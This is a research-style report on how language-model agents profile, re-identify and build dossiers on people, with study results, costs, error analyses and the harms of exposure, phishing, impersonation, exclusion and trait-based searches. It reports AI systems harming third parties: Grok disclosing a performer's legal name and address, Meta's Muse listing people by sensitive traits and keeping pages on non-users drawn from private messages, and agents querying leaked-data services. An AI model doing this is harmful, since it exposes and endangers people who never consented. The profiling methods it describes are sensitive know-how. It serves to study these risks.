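Discarding a model's less confident answers helps to remove wrong names, but it works better for some people than others. When Wen and Li kept only the answers that a model marked as high or very high confidence, the six strongest configurations were right 89% to 97% of the time. Across all configurations, 90% of these answers were right for professors but only 48% for actors. A professor's field, university and publications usually point to one person, while dozens of actors share the credits of any film. A searcher who relied on the overall figure would therefore trust the answers about actors far too much.

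The scoring was also lenient, because Wen and Li counted a name as correct if its spelling was close enough to the true one, which allows for typing errors and nicknames. On their measure, "Derek Whitlock" scores about 0.85 against "Dana Whitlock", and the pass mark was 0.80. Wrong guesses with the right surname are presumably rare, so this should not change the results much, but it would hide cases where the guess was a relative of the right person.

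When the right person had appeared in the search results but the agent chose somebody else, it named a specific wrong person 82% of the time. Suppose "tapering_again" is another physiotherapist with a seven-year-old who also ran a marathon in 4:07. Then Dana doesn't have multiple sclerosis, but a stranger's dossier reports that she does and has hidden it from her employer. To disprove this, she would probably have to show people her medical records or find and expose the person who wrote the post.

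## Profiling: what agents can find and infer about a named person

Profiling starts with a known person and collects as much as possible about them, whereas re-identification starts with an account or a record and looks for its owner. A single search can involve both. For example, an agent profiling Dana Whitlock has to identify the account "tapering_again" as hers before it can add a diagnosis to her profile.

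### Stated, inferred and joined facts

The simplest entries in a profile are facts written on a page. Dana's work treating running injuries is listed on the clinic's staff page, and the agent only has to copy it. Chen and colleagues call this tier direct identifiable information. Their examples are full names, email addresses, phone numbers and links to a person's own pages, all of which an ordinary search engine can find by keyword. Such facts are often harmless, but an agent needs them to tell which pages are about the same person.

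An agent can also infer facts that a page only implies, which Chen and colleagues call contextually inferred information. In one of their examples, a blogger complains about waiting for a hook turn on the way to work and about the price of "34d" in a shop, and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. Melbourne is known for hook turns, in which drivers turn right from the left-hand lane. 34D is a bra size, and *Twin Peaks* first aired in 1990 and 1991. So the blogger is probably a woman aged 45 to 50 who lives in Melbourne. The idea of using language models for this comes from Robin Staab and colleagues' *Beyond Memorization* (2023).

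None of these clues is conclusive. The blogger may have been shopping for a partner, or may have watched repeats years later. An agent that records "female, 45–50, Melbourne" without the clues is presenting reasonable guesses as facts.

The third tier is joined facts, the aggregated mosaic information mentioned earlier. One volunteer in a test by Chen and colleagues had a homepage that linked to a social media account about hobbies. The agent found that this person often posted from cafés near their workplace in one city, spent weekends in another, and regularly reviewed expensive restaurants in both. It combined these details to work out the weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough estimate of disposable income. The volunteer confirmed all of it and was deeply shocked. Most of the evidence came from one account, so joining facts can't be sharply separated from inferring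 them, but no single post would have revealed any of these findings.

A stated fact is wrong if the page is wrong or describes somebody else. An inferred fact can also be wrong because the agent reasoned badly, and a joined fact depends on every step that led to it. A conclusion that needs three independent steps, each 90% likely to be right, has about a 73% chance of being right.

People also seem to mind joined facts the most. Chen and colleagues asked 60 participants to rate how invasive it would be for a stranger to have each kind of information in a series of scenarios. Ratings were lowest for stated facts, higher for inferred facts and highest for joined facts. But the same participants disagreed about whether investigating public information invades privacy at all, with answers ranging from "not an invasion" to "severe invasion". These responses are compatible, since someone can accept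 that anyone may read the marathon results and still object to a stranger learning about Dana's illness.

It is harder to tell whether participants objected to combining the information or to what it revealed. A daily routine is more sensitive than an email address, however a stranger learns it. A cleaner test would ask about one fact, such as a home address, and vary only whether the stranger read it somewhere or deduced it.

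### How much IcebergExplorer found

Chen and colleagues tested IcebergExplorer on the 30 computer science researchers mentioned earlier. Reviewers checked the results and removed duplicates and entries too vague to verify. Human experts profiled the same researchers for comparison. The table gives averages per person.

| Searcher | Facts returned | Facts correct | Photos correct | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
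| IcebergExplorer with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9 | 93% | 83% | 21 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4o | 70.3 | 92% | 77% | 5 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1 | 100.7 | 79% | 77% | 14 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with Qwen3 | 19.2 | 78% | 15% | 2 minutes |
| GPT-4o with search and reasoning only | 9.2 | 92% | 0% | 5 minutes |
| Human experts | 15.4 | 100% | 40% | 18 minutes |

The two GPT-4o rows show the same accuracy and about the same time, but IcebergExplorer returned more than seven times as many facts. The gain therefore came from the search loop built around the model, which anyone with some programming skill could imitate. The loop still needs a suitable model, since with Qwen3 it returned only 19 facts per person.

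The human experts made no mistakes, but in roughly the time they took to find 15 facts, the Gemini version found about 89 true ones and 7 false ones. The GPT-4.1 version returned the most facts, but about 21 were false. Which result is better depends on the searcher, since a scammer can tolerate 7 false facts to get 74 more true ones, but a recruiter probably shouldn't.

In their summary, Chen and colleagues claim accuracy above 90% within 10 minutes for under $3. The general claim is fair, but no single row of the results fully supports it. The cost they give is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took 21 minutes. GPT-4o took under 10 minutes and was presumably cheap too, since it processed about 40% less text, but it refused to profile 30% of the researchers.

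The number of facts found is also a poor measure of how much privacy a person has lost. The agent most often found people's accomplishments and their presence on other sites, and a researcher's 40 publications matter less to their privacy than one home address. Gemini's accuracy averaged 93%, but it ranged from 59% to 100% depending on the category of information.

Researchers are unusually easy to profile, so Chen and colleagues ran a second test on 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations, who checked the facts about themselves. Using GPT-4.1, the agent found an average of 68 valid facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers judged 92% of its facts correct. With the same model, the figure for researchers was 79%. The difference probably comes from how the facts were checked, since the agent is unlikely to be more accurate about people with less information online. Volunteers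 can confirm from memory facts that an outside checker would have to reject for lack of evidence.

The agent's links were less reliable than its facts. Nearly all the links for the researchers led to working pages about the right person, but only 70% of those for the volunteers did. Someone checking a volunteer's profile would often have opened a dead or irrelevant page, even though most of the facts were true.

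Chen and colleagues also tested whether the profiles were useful. They had a model suggest jobs, products and titles for posts, basing half of the suggestions on the agent's profile and half on less information or none. The volunteers then picked the suggestions they found most appealing without knowing which were which. 87% to 90% of their picks came from the profile when the other suggestions used no information, and 70% to 80% did when the other suggestions drew on a model that could search and reason. Chance would give 50%, so the profile's extra facts improved the suggestions, but by less when compared with a model that could search.

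Three-quarters of the volunteers found information published without their consent. All of them said they had no control over the sources.

### Profiling an account that has no name

*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* describes AutoProfiler, which needs only a pseudonymous account to start from, whereas IcebergExplorer needs a name. AutoProfiler extracts attributes from the user's posts, including gender, occupation, health conditions and relationships. Its developers estimate that it is more than 120 times faster and 50 times cheaper than human profilers.

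They tested it on two collections of real activity and one synthetic dataset. Accuracy is easy to check on synthetic users because whoever invents them decides the right answers in advance. But those answers may be easier to infer from invented posts than from real ones, so results on the real accounts are the better guide to the risk.

A profile can be harmful even without a name. The attributes AutoProfiler extracts are the same kind of quasi-identifiers that the matching systems in the previous section use. If it listed "tapering_again" as a physiotherapist in her early forties with one child and a 4:07 marathon, finding her name would take little further searching. The searcher wouldn't need to have heard of Dana, since an agent could profile every user of the forum and try to identify only those who seemed worth the effort. The platform itself could also use the profile without learning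 her name, for instance to choose which advertisements she sees.

### Three investigators against an agent

The tests of IcebergExplorer measured precision but not recall. Paleka and colleagues at ETH Zurich, Cedar Research and the evaluation group METR came closer to measuring recall. They first wrote 88 questions about seven consenting volunteers, on topics such as family, relationships and where each person lived, and then scored each searcher by the share answered correctly.

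Antipov (2026) reports in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* that three professional private investigators were hired at an average of $72 an hour. They worked for about four hours and could use their normal tools, paid databases and AI services.

| Searcher | Average cost | Questions answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investigators | $284 | 55% |
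| Agent with a small budget | $16 | 55% |
| Agent with a larger budget | $70 | 78% |

This is why Paleka and colleagues claim that agents match professionals at one-eighteenth of the cost. The agent also answered 15 questions that none of the three investigators could.

There were about 12.6 questions per volunteer. If each investigation covered one volunteer, the investigators' correct answers cost about $41 each, and the agent's first seven cost a little over $2 each. The agent's next three cost much more, about $19 each, but that is still less than half the cost of the investigators' answers.

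Antipov notes that the investigators could not interview witnesses, visit places or use certain sources that are unavailable online. Much of what clients pay detectives for happens offline. For example, a detective can quickly find out who lives in a house by asking a neighbour. The test therefore compares only desk research, and it doesn't quite compare humans with machines, because the investigators could use AI services.

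Seven volunteers is also a small sample. If all 88 questions were independent, the agent's 78% would have a margin of error of about nine points either way. But questions about the same person are not independent, since all the questions about a volunteer with a talkative family may be easy to answer. The agent's lead of 23 points is probably real, but the factor of 18 could easily have been different with seven other people or three other investigators.

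Paleka and colleagues mention that the agent went beyond web search, for example by brute-forcing subdomains and inferring time zones from Git commits. A subdomain is the part that comes before a site's main address, and brute-forcing means trying likely names until one leads to a page, which may not be listed by any search engine. Git is the software most programmers use to track changes to their code. It stamps each saved change, called a commit, with the local time and time zone set on the programmer's computer, so a few years of commits can show roughly where somebody lived and when they travelled.

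According to Antipov, the agent could also query commercial databases, including services that search leaked data. It had no access to closed government or company systems. The study's "sources that anyone can query" therefore include more than pages that someone chose to publish. Koenig's definition of open source allows paid look-ups but not crimes, so it is debatable whether the definition covers a stolen customer list once a company sells searches of it.

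### Eighty-nine people read about themselves

Questions written in advance can't cover findings that nobody expects, so in their second study Paleka and colleagues had the agent write full dossiers on about 140 volunteers and asked each volunteer to judge their own. Eighty-nine read their whole dossier and completed the questionnaire.

Each of the 12,800-word dossiers cost about $100 to produce. Readers rated their accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average. The median reader counted 11 surprising findings, and 27% thought the information could seriously harm them or people close to them, 爱范儿 reports. The sources differ on what about 80% of readers reported. Antipov says they saw at least one fact they considered extremely hard to find, while 爱范儿 says at least one finding shocked them.

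Some of the findings would upset almost anyone. The agent worked out the dates of one volunteer's relationships with a former and a current partner, noticed that they overlapped, and so exposed an affair the volunteer thought was well hidden. It found one person's undisclosed relative in the senior ranks of the military and another's relative in a psychiatric institution. One dossier mentioned a father who had disappeared years earlier, which most of the volunteer's friends didn't know. In these cases the agent was also profiling a partner or relative, and the volunteer couldn't consent on that person's behalf.

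Another volunteer was sure their home address wasn't online and concluded that the agent must have deduced it. That may be right, but people don't know everything that others have published about them, and this agent could buy look-ups from commercial databases. It may have found the address in a record the volunteer had never seen. A volunteer's surprise at a finding doesn't show that the agent inferred it.

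The median estimate of 30 hours of human work is also a guess by people who mostly don't investigate others for a living. Antipov reports that 12% doubted a specialist could have produced the dossier. 爱范儿 calculates that 30 hours at the investigators' rates would cost about $2,200, or 22 times what the agent cost. That is close to the factor of 18 from the other study, which is some reassurance, although the factor of 22 depends on the guessed hours.

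A $100 dossier is a different product from IcebergExplorer's list of facts, which costs under $3. The prospective patient who would pay $5 to know more about Dana could buy the list but wouldn't commission the dossier. An employer or a jealous former partner might well pay for either.

The 51 or so volunteers who didn't finish may have reacted differently from the 89 who did. Reading 12,800 words takes about an hour, and someone with a dull dossier could easily have given up. Someone badly frightened by the first page might also have stopped. With the missing answers, the 27% could have been higher or lower.

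### Nearly every dossier contained a mistake

About 97% of the participants found at least one error in their dossier. Yet when the researchers went through the dossiers of 20 volunteers in detail, only about 3% of the claims were false, and another 2% or so could not be settled either way, according to Antipov. These figures sound contradictory, but a long document needs only a low error rate to contain a mistake somewhere. If each claim has a 3% chance of being false and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false claim among $n$ is

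$$1 - 0.97^n.$$

Setting this equal to 0.97 gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.03}{\ln 0.97} \approx 115.$$

A dossier with 115 claims would therefore have a 97% chance of containing an error, and it would contain three or four on average.

That would be only one claim for every 111 words, and the dossiers were probably denser. With one claim for every 40 words, a dossier would make 320 claims, about ten of them false, and practically no dossier would be free of errors. Yet 3% of readers found no mistake, presumably in part because errors come in clusters. If an agent attaches the wrong Dana Whitlock's pages to a profile, the profile will have the wrong job, address and ex-husband, while other profiles may have no errors at all. Readers also miss some errors because they don't know every fact about themselves, such as where a grandparent was born.

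Most of these errors do little damage. Of the false statements that the study assessed, 13% could have caused serious harm, according to 爱范儿. If a dossier contains ten false claims, about one of them could be seriously harmful. This estimate describes the risk more usefully than "97% accurate", though it is rough because the figure of ten is an assumption.

The 3% also depends on how many easy claims a dossier contains. In an invented example, a dossier makes 200 claims. The agent copied 180 of them from reliable pages and got 1% wrong, and it deduced the other 20 and got 21% wrong. That makes about six false claims, or 3% overall, but about one in five of the deductions would mislead a reader who relied on them. Adding another hundred true claims about publications would lower the overall error rate without making the deductions more accurate. Any single error rate for a dossier can hide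 a difference like this.

For the same reason, the rates of false claims, 3% for Paleka and colleagues' agent and 7% for IcebergExplorer, don't show that the former is more than twice as accurate. The two teams profiled different people and divided their text into claims differently. Paleka and colleagues also spent over 30 times as much per person, and published more than six months later.

### False claims among true ones

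爱范儿 points out that people believe a false claim more readily when it sits in a long report full of true ones. A reader who checks ten claims and finds them all correct has good reason to trust the author more, but only weak evidence that the rest of the report is free of errors. If 3% of the claims are false, a sample of ten will contain no false ones about 74% of the time.

Readers also tend to check the claims that are easiest to confirm. The patient can easily confirm that Dana works at the clinic and treats running injuries, because the agent copied both facts from a public page, but would have to ask Dana to confirm the diagnosis. So readers gain trust mostly by checking stated facts, then extend that trust to joined facts, which are more likely to be wrong.

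A false claim can also seem convincing because it matches other details about the person. If "tapering_again" is somebody else, the sentence about Dana's diagnosis will still fit her profession, her daughter's age and her finishing time. The agent chose the forum post because it matched those details, so a reader who takes the match as further confirmation is counting the same evidence twice.

Some errors are judgments, which are even harder to disprove. 爱范儿 reports that the agent wrongly accused one participant of exaggerating their achievements, and that the participant said such an accusation could destroy a career. A document can show that a birth year is wrong, but a claim that someone overstates their record is an opinion about the documents. An employer who has just found every date and job title in the dossier to be correct may see no reason to doubt the accusation, and probably won't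 call the applicant to ask about it.

### Who is easy to profile

Everyone in these studies agreed to take part, as research ethics requires. People who work hard to stay offline or have something to hide are presumably less willing to let a machine profile them. About half of the participants in *Profiling for Pennies* were scholars, and Chen and colleagues accept that this may make their results an upper limit. Paleka and colleagues have understandably withheld their agent because of the risk of misuse, so other teams can't run it on other kinds of people.

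Exposure depends a lot on small habits. Chen and colleagues found that many people use the same nickname or picture on several sites, and that a distinctive username spares a searcher most of the work of telling apart people with the same name. Personal pages often link directly to the owner's other accounts. Public likes and follows can reveal political views that a person has never written about. Files can also carry details that their owners never see. In one set of tests, seven of the 49 photographs that the agent collected still had hidden data, such as the camera, creator or location, and 15 of 49 PDF files named their author and the software used.

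What an agent can find about someone also depends on what other people publish. Schools and employers published much of what the agent found, and web archives can keep a page after its owner has deleted it. Someone who has never opened a social media account may still appear in a university newsletter, a sister's holiday photographs and a running club's results.

Public records also differ by country. Finland makes tax records public and North Carolina its voter roll, while many countries publish neither, so the same agent would find a Finn's income more easily than a German's. Chen and colleagues leave differences between cultures to future work. Recall measured on volunteers from one or two countries doesn't necessarily apply elsewhere.

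People with little online presence will get shorter profiles, but not necessarily more accurate ones, because most of the pages a search returns may be about other people with the same name. An agent told to write a long dossier on a retired bus driver called David Smith could fill it with facts about other David Smiths.

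## Harms: what profiles are used for and who is hurt

Most people who might look up Dana Whitlock mean her no harm. But the dossier that helps a patient learn about her practice could also lead a stranger to the Alder Street playground, help a fraudster write to her in the charity's name, or make her lose a job. An agent contributes to each of these harms differently, and the evidence that it does real damage is much stronger for some than for others.

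| Route to harm | What happens to the person | What an agent makes cheaper | Best evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure | Someone reveals or acts on their address, real name or secret | Finding a current address; linking a pseudonym to a name | Documented attacks using profiles made by hand; a documented exposure by a chatbot |
| Deception | Someone tricks them or poses as them | Researching the target and writing the message | Experiments |
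| Exclusion | An employer, landlord or lender turns them down | Checking every applicant instead of a few | An experiment on human employers; documented cases of mistaken identity |
| State targeting | Officials watch, arrest or deport them | Sorting large collections and choosing targets | Documented use, with little on what followed |
| Self-censorship | They stop posting or asking for help | Nothing directly, since people react to the low cost itself | Forecasts based on older surveillance |

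### Exposure

Doxing means publishing details that identify or locate someone without their consent, usually so that others will harass them. Recorded Future (2024), a threat intelligence company, judged that violent extremists in the United States almost certainly dox people to make physical attacks and hacking easier. It judged that a home address, email address or phone number is enough to do this. This is an analysts' judgement, not a count of cases, but some cases fit it. In 1999 Liam Youens paid an online information broker to find out where Amy Boyer worked, then went there and killed her. In 2020 a lawyer with a dossier on the federal judge Esther Salas went to her home in New Jersey and shot her husband and son, killing the son.

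Neither killer used an agent. A person's address is often for sale on a people-search site for a few dollars, so an agent adds little when the target has a distinctive name and a listed home. It adds more when the target has moved, changed her name or written under a pseudonym, because the searcher then has to link separate records.

Outing someone means revealing a fact they have kept from a particular audience, and it depends even more on linking. Dana can be harmed if her employer learns about her diagnosis, even if nobody visits her house. In a documented case described earlier, the AI system Grok exposed an adult performer in this way by disclosing their legal name and address.

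A photograph can start the same process. Michigan Public (2023) describes the controversy over stalkers using PimEyes, a face search site open to anyone, for surveillance. The journalist Kashmir Hill imagined a person you bump into on a train taking your photo, finding out your name and posting about you. In 2023 that person would still have had to do the rest of the research by hand.

It is still unclear how often a profile made by an agent leads to an attack. Researchers can't ethically test this by giving profiles to stalkers, attackers don't usually disclose which software they used, and victims may never learn how an attacker found them. The small number of known cases is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be if attacks were easy to trace to these profiles.

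### Deception

A profile also helps someone deceive the person profiled or impersonate them. Kim and colleagues tested both uses, along with the earlier step of collecting contact details, on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. These models all date from 2024 and are now far behind the best ones.

In the collection test described earlier, the agent that could search and open pages found 570 computer science professors with GPT-4o and 612 with Claude, while Gemini refused the task. The agent then looked for four more details about each professor it had found.

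| Detail | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Email address | 95.9% | 94.6% |
| Office address | 91.2% | 88.6% |
| Personal web page | 77.7% | 92.0% |
| Phone number | 71.4% | 62.4% |

Kim and colleagues' abstract presents the 95.9% as precision, but the measure is more lenient because the agent had five tries at each detail and the researchers counted a success if any answer matched what was online. The difference matters for phone numbers, since a caller would have to work out which answer was right, but it hardly matters for email, because a fraudster can write to all five addresses.

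The agent also found the names of students in 50 of the professors' laboratories, with precision and recall both above 90%. The version that could search but not open pages mostly failed to find them. Students publish less about themselves than professors do, but their supervisors' websites list them. A search-only agent collected contact details in about nine seconds per person, at a cost of about two cents each.

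For the impersonation test, the agent received a professor's name, university and a claim to promote, and wrote a social media post of 500 to 700 words in that professor's voice. The test used 50 professors and two claims. One claim was that people should do research on AI, and the other was that language models are highly secure against misuse, which a computer scientist would be less likely to write.

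When GPT-4o had full web access, judges accepted 93.9% of its posts making the first claim as authentic, compared with 75.5% when it had no web access. For the second claim, the figures were 73.5% and 40.8%. Web access made the most difference for Claude on the second claim, where acceptance rose from 6.1% to 69.4%.

The same three language models judged the posts by majority vote. On a sample of 270 posts, they agreed with human reviewers more than 90% of the time about whether a post seemed authentic, which gives the method some support. But Kim and colleagues could not compare the posts with real ones by these professors on the same subjects. The 93.9% therefore measures whether a post is plausible to someone who has looked the professor up. A colleague who knows how the professor writes might not believe it, and the impostor would also need a convincing account to post from.

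The phishing test comes closest to measuring an effect on victims. Phishing means tricking people into clicking a harmful link or giving up a password, and spear phishing tailors the message to one target. Sixty people, just over half of them academic researchers, each read seven emails written by a model. The model was given only the person's email address, and in most cases it searched the web for that address before writing. The table gives the share of people who said they would click the link.

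| Email | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General, written without web search | 10% | 21.7% |
| General, with web search | 20% | 26.7% |
| Request to update login details, with web search | 25% | 33.3% |
| General, with web search, sender from another institution | Not tested | 46.7% |

The highest click rate in the seven conditions was 46.67%, or 28 of 60 people. The abstract misreports this rate as the amount by which agents increased clicks. Searching the web for the target added six people who clicked with GPT-4o and three with Claude, and a gain of three could easily be chance. Changing the sender's institution added twelve, more than web search did with either model.

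Participants in the study saw the phishing emails in a survey, not in their inboxes. They knew that a model had used information about them to write the messages, and they saw no genuine emails for comparison. This could bias the results in either direction, because people who expect a trick are more careful, but clicking in a survey carries no risk.

The emails worked better on researchers, who have more about them online. At most 12% of the researchers said that nothing in a given email matched them, but as many as 41% of the other professionals said this about some emails written with web search. Giving Claude web access did not change the click rate among the other professionals.

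In 2024, Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues ran a stronger test with models of the same generation, sending emails to 101 volunteers. About 54% of recipients clicked on links in messages that an AI system had researched and written by itself, the same rate as for messages by human experts. The rate for ordinary phishing emails was 12%. This supports the claim that automated spear phishing works. Work with newer models also supports the collection result, since the agent that Chen and colleagues built finds far more than contact details. The impersonation result has the least support from other work.

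In at least one documented case, a stalker gave a personal profile to AI chatbots. James Florence, a Massachusetts man who pleaded guilty to cyberstalking in 2025, had set up chatbots to pose as a university professor he was harassing. He gave them her home address and other details, and one of them invited a user to come over. He had gathered the details himself. A search agent could have gathered some of them, but not all, because he had known her for years.

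Pictures are another way to impersonate someone. In July 2026 Meta launched an image generator that let anyone who knew the username of a public Instagram account make pictures with the account owner's face. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026) reports that the feature was on by default and sent no notification, and that Meta removed it after three days.

### Exclusion from jobs, homes and credit

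In tests by Chen and colleagues, human experts took 18 minutes to research each person. At that rate, an employer would need about 60 hours to research 200 job applicants by hand. An agent could profile all 200 for $600, at $3 each. The main change is that employers could research every applicant before the first interview, including the many who never meet anyone from the company.

Alessandro Acquisti and Christina Fong tested what employers do with such information in *An Experiment in Hiring Discrimination via Online Social Networks* (2020). They sent applications to more than 4,000 American employers. The résumés left out the candidates' religion and sexual orientation, but social media profiles under the same names revealed them. Overall, callback rates were similar for the Muslim and Christian candidates, and for the gay and straight candidates. In more Republican areas, however, the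 Muslim candidate got fewer callbacks than the Christian candidate.

Only a minority of the employers appeared to look applicants up online, which would have kept the overall difference small. The effect could be larger if software looked up every applicant automatically, though it could be smaller if the software passed on only information relevant to the job.

The documented exclusions caused by agents mostly involve mistaken identity, like the fiddler's cancelled concert. No court has yet tested the allegations in the lawsuit against Eightfold AI. Exclusion based on a correct profile is harder to document, because rejected applicants seldom get a reason that mentions the search. Lenders in the United States, however, must give reasons for refusing credit, which makes a secret web profile a risky basis for refusing a loan. Harm from agents in lending has been predicted but not yet documented.

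Businesses can also profile people they already serve. A company that uses a customer-monitoring agent, such as Outlit's, already has its customers' names, email addresses and purchases, so it could match web pages to the right person more easily than a stranger could. It can argue that customers want it to notice when they are unhappy. Most customers would probably expect it to read their complaints, but not to read their posts on a patients' forum and then decide whether they are worth keeping as customers. This kind of harm is also a prediction.

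### Searching for people by a sensitive trait

All of these uses start with a person the searcher has a reason to look up. A searcher can also start with a trait and look for people who have it.

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can send emails, book travel and buy things, on 8 September 2026. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes it as more proactive than a typical chatbot and built to run for longer. Journalists at Hunterbrook, an American news outlet with an affiliated investment fund, then spent two days asking it to find members of particular groups. Antipov lists the groups:

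- undocumented immigrants
- transgender teachers in public schools
- poll workers
- Iranian dissidents
- agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE)
- serving US Navy sailors, and military families about to move
- women who had written about ordering abortion pills in states that ban them

Other requests covered supporters of Israel and of Palestine, people at protests, and music accounts tied to particular gangs. Muse returned 10 to 100 accounts per request. It drew on posts, comments, replies, profile descriptions, videos, and current and former usernames across Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It sometimes added a full name or employer from the open web. It refused requests inconsistently.

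The journalists also tested Muse on pseudonymous accounts. It named one person whose identity news organisations had withheld for fear of persecution. It also linked several pseudonymous accounts to a single owner, and matched a private Instagram profile to a real person using the profile's username and information on the open web.

Even when individual profiles are very cheap, the expense of profiling many people to find the few with a particular trait gives those few some protection. Searching by trait removes it. Suppose one public school teacher in 200 is transgender. Finding 50 of them by profiling teachers one at a time would take about 10,000 profiles, which costs $30,000 at $3 each. With a search by trait, someone could request the list in one sentence. It could include people who had never attracted anyone's attention and whom the searcher didn't know existed.

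Some people on such lists no doubt state the trait openly in their profiles. Even so, a list helps someone who wants to threaten them all in a way that the separate posts do not. Lists also have innocent uses, such as finding patients with a rare disease for a trial, but a researcher can usually post a notice and let the patients come forward.

The lists may also be wrong. The number of accounts returned doesn't show how many belong to people who have the trait. If only 80 of the 100 accounts on a list of undocumented immigrants belong to undocumented immigrants, the owners of the other 20 face the same threats even though they aren't undocumented.

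Hunterbrook disclosed a short position in Meta, so it stood to gain if the share price fell. That gave it a reason to pick alarming examples. Two days of tests are also not enough to establish how often such requests succeed. Hunterbrook is less likely to have invented the lists, since Meta could check the requests against its own records.

Meta's terms forbid using its AI services to violate people's privacy or conduct surveillance, but its case for Muse's safety is mainly about protecting the user. SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy* says the agent and the user's data are kept in a dedicated virtual machine, a walled-off computer in Meta's cloud. A second agent, Sentinel, checks Muse's internet traffic and has to ask the user before sensitive actions. None of this protects a stranger whose posts Muse reads. Antipov points out that outside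 assistants can't search Facebook and Instagram posts the same way because Meta offers no general access to them, so Meta controls the main source that made these lists possible.

Meta is stricter about lists that other people publish. It blocks links to ICE List, a wiki that names ICE agents, although ICE agents were among the groups that Muse agreed to look for. Engadget's *Meta blocks links to ICE List, a Wiki that names agents* reports that Meta, when asked why, cited its ban on disclosing personally identifiable information. Meta did not answer whether public LinkedIn profiles would break the same rule.

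Police have a similar tool for cars. *Flock's new AI tool lets police search people by movement* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a WIRED investigation of software that lets officers search for people by how they travel, without a number plate, a name or a suspected crime. This software also starts with a pattern and finds people who fit it, though it doesn't build web profiles.

### Pages about people who never signed up

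Muse also keeps records on people its users know. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse Is Spying on All Your Friends and Family* that its internal instructions are to maintain a "page for every person in the user's life" and update these pages hourly. Karan Joshi, an AI safety researcher, extracted the instructions and gave them to WIRED. Tech Times' *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026) reports that the pages cover relationships, personal history and ways to strengthen the connection. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse Is Building Dossiers on Your Friends and Family* (2026), the material comes from the user's chats, messages and emails, and the people described need not use Muse.

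If Dana tells a friend about her diagnosis in a private message and the friend uses Muse, the diagnosis may end up on a page about Dana under her real name. Muse wouldn't have to link a forum post to her, because the friend's address book already identifies her. The argument that a profile only repeats public facts doesn't apply here, because Dana shared the diagnosis privately.

Some of this is arguably reasonable. An assistant that books a dinner needs to know who Dana is and that she has a daughter, and people have always kept notes on birthdays and allergies. But few people update those notes every hour or store them with an advertising company. Joshi told WIRED that Meta is "trying to know you like a friend", and called this creepy.

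The extracted instructions are good evidence of what Meta designed Muse to do, but they don't show what the pages contain in practice, how accurate they are, or whether anyone other than the user has read one. Theft is the most obvious danger. According to Antipov, an outside researcher reported a flaw in September 2026 that could have given an attacker access to another user's virtual machine, including its emails and files, and Meta strengthened its safety warnings. If an attacker had used such a flaw, the victims could have included people who had never heard of Muse and had no account through which Meta could notify them.

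### Police and governments

Clearview's InquiryIQ prototype, which WIRED reported on in September 2026, would save police the hours it takes to learn who someone is after getting a name from a face match. According to Gulf News, Clearview calls it an "analyst assistant" for repetitive research and argues that automating the steps could leave a clearer record of how investigators found each fact.

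A detective's browsing often leaves no record that a defence lawyer can examine, so a log of searches could help, but only if someone outside the police gets to read it. Even then, the log wouldn't by itself show that an address belongs to a different person with the same name. Clearview has not released the tool, so any harm from it is still a prediction.

Clearview can also cite benefits from its existing products. Clearview AI's *Long Island Missing Child Rescue Operation Results in Successful Location* (2026) reports that an operation with the National Child Protection Task Force located 34 missing children and teenagers. The company has an interest in making this claim, and the total doesn't show how many of the children investigators would have found without face search. Still, finding even a few of them sooner would be a serious benefit to weigh in deciding whether police should have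 such tools.

Governments already use general-purpose models to choose whom to watch. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that people linked to state bodies in Mali, China and Iran had used Claude to process information they had collected and pick out possible surveillance targets. Antipov reports that the targets included dissidents, politicians, journalists and human rights defenders. The users had not needed Anthropic's most powerful models. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and lets one operator do the work of many specialists.

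The saving comes mainly after collection, when someone has to read the material, connect people to one another and decide who matters. Mali is therefore a more worrying example than China, because a rich state could already pay thousands of analysts, while a shortage of analysts may have protected a poor state's critics.

In its defence, Anthropic says it forbids the use of its products for mass domestic surveillance, banned every account it found, and strengthened its safeguards. The bans are to its credit, but a company can only ban the accounts it detects. In February 2025 OpenAI reported a surveillance tool linked to the Chinese state, "Peer Review", which monitored anti-state speech on Western social media. According to the AI Incident Database, the tool probably ran on Meta's Llama, which anyone can download, and OpenAI discovered it when a developer apparently used its technology to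 debug the code. If the developer had avoided OpenAI's technology, the company might not have found the tool.

The companies whose products were involved have documented these uses. Antipov does not trace any arrest or assault to a list that Claude helped to make. Such outcomes are plausible in all three countries, but proving one would require records that the security services are unlikely to release.

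Cushing and Masnick describe a leaked document, obtained by 404 Media, about the tools available to ICE officials in the United States. The tools include smartphone location data, face recognition apps, and software for approaching people online under a false identity. An agent that merged the results would save officials from having to move between the tools.

ICE also pays for protection against profiling. *ICE Is Paying an AI Firm to Hide the Identities of Agents* (Loftus, 2026) reports on a leaked memo in which an official tells employees that the technology will keep them safe. Some people worry that the agency could use it to find whistleblowers. This worry is about future use, but it is reasonable, because software that monitors the web for mentions of ICE staff would also detect staff who talk to reporters.

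### People who stop posting

Dana could protect herself by never posting about her illness. She would then lose the advice she was asking for, and the next physiotherapist with the same diagnosis would not be able to read the answers. If she stays silent because she thinks somebody might profile her, these losses occur even if nobody ever profiles her.

The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found something similar in *Chilling Effects* (2016). Visits to Wikipedia articles related to terrorism fell after June 2013, when newspapers revealed how much internet traffic American intelligence agencies were collecting. Reading an encyclopedia is legal, and few of those readers can have been in danger, so many people seem to have avoided the articles as a precaution.

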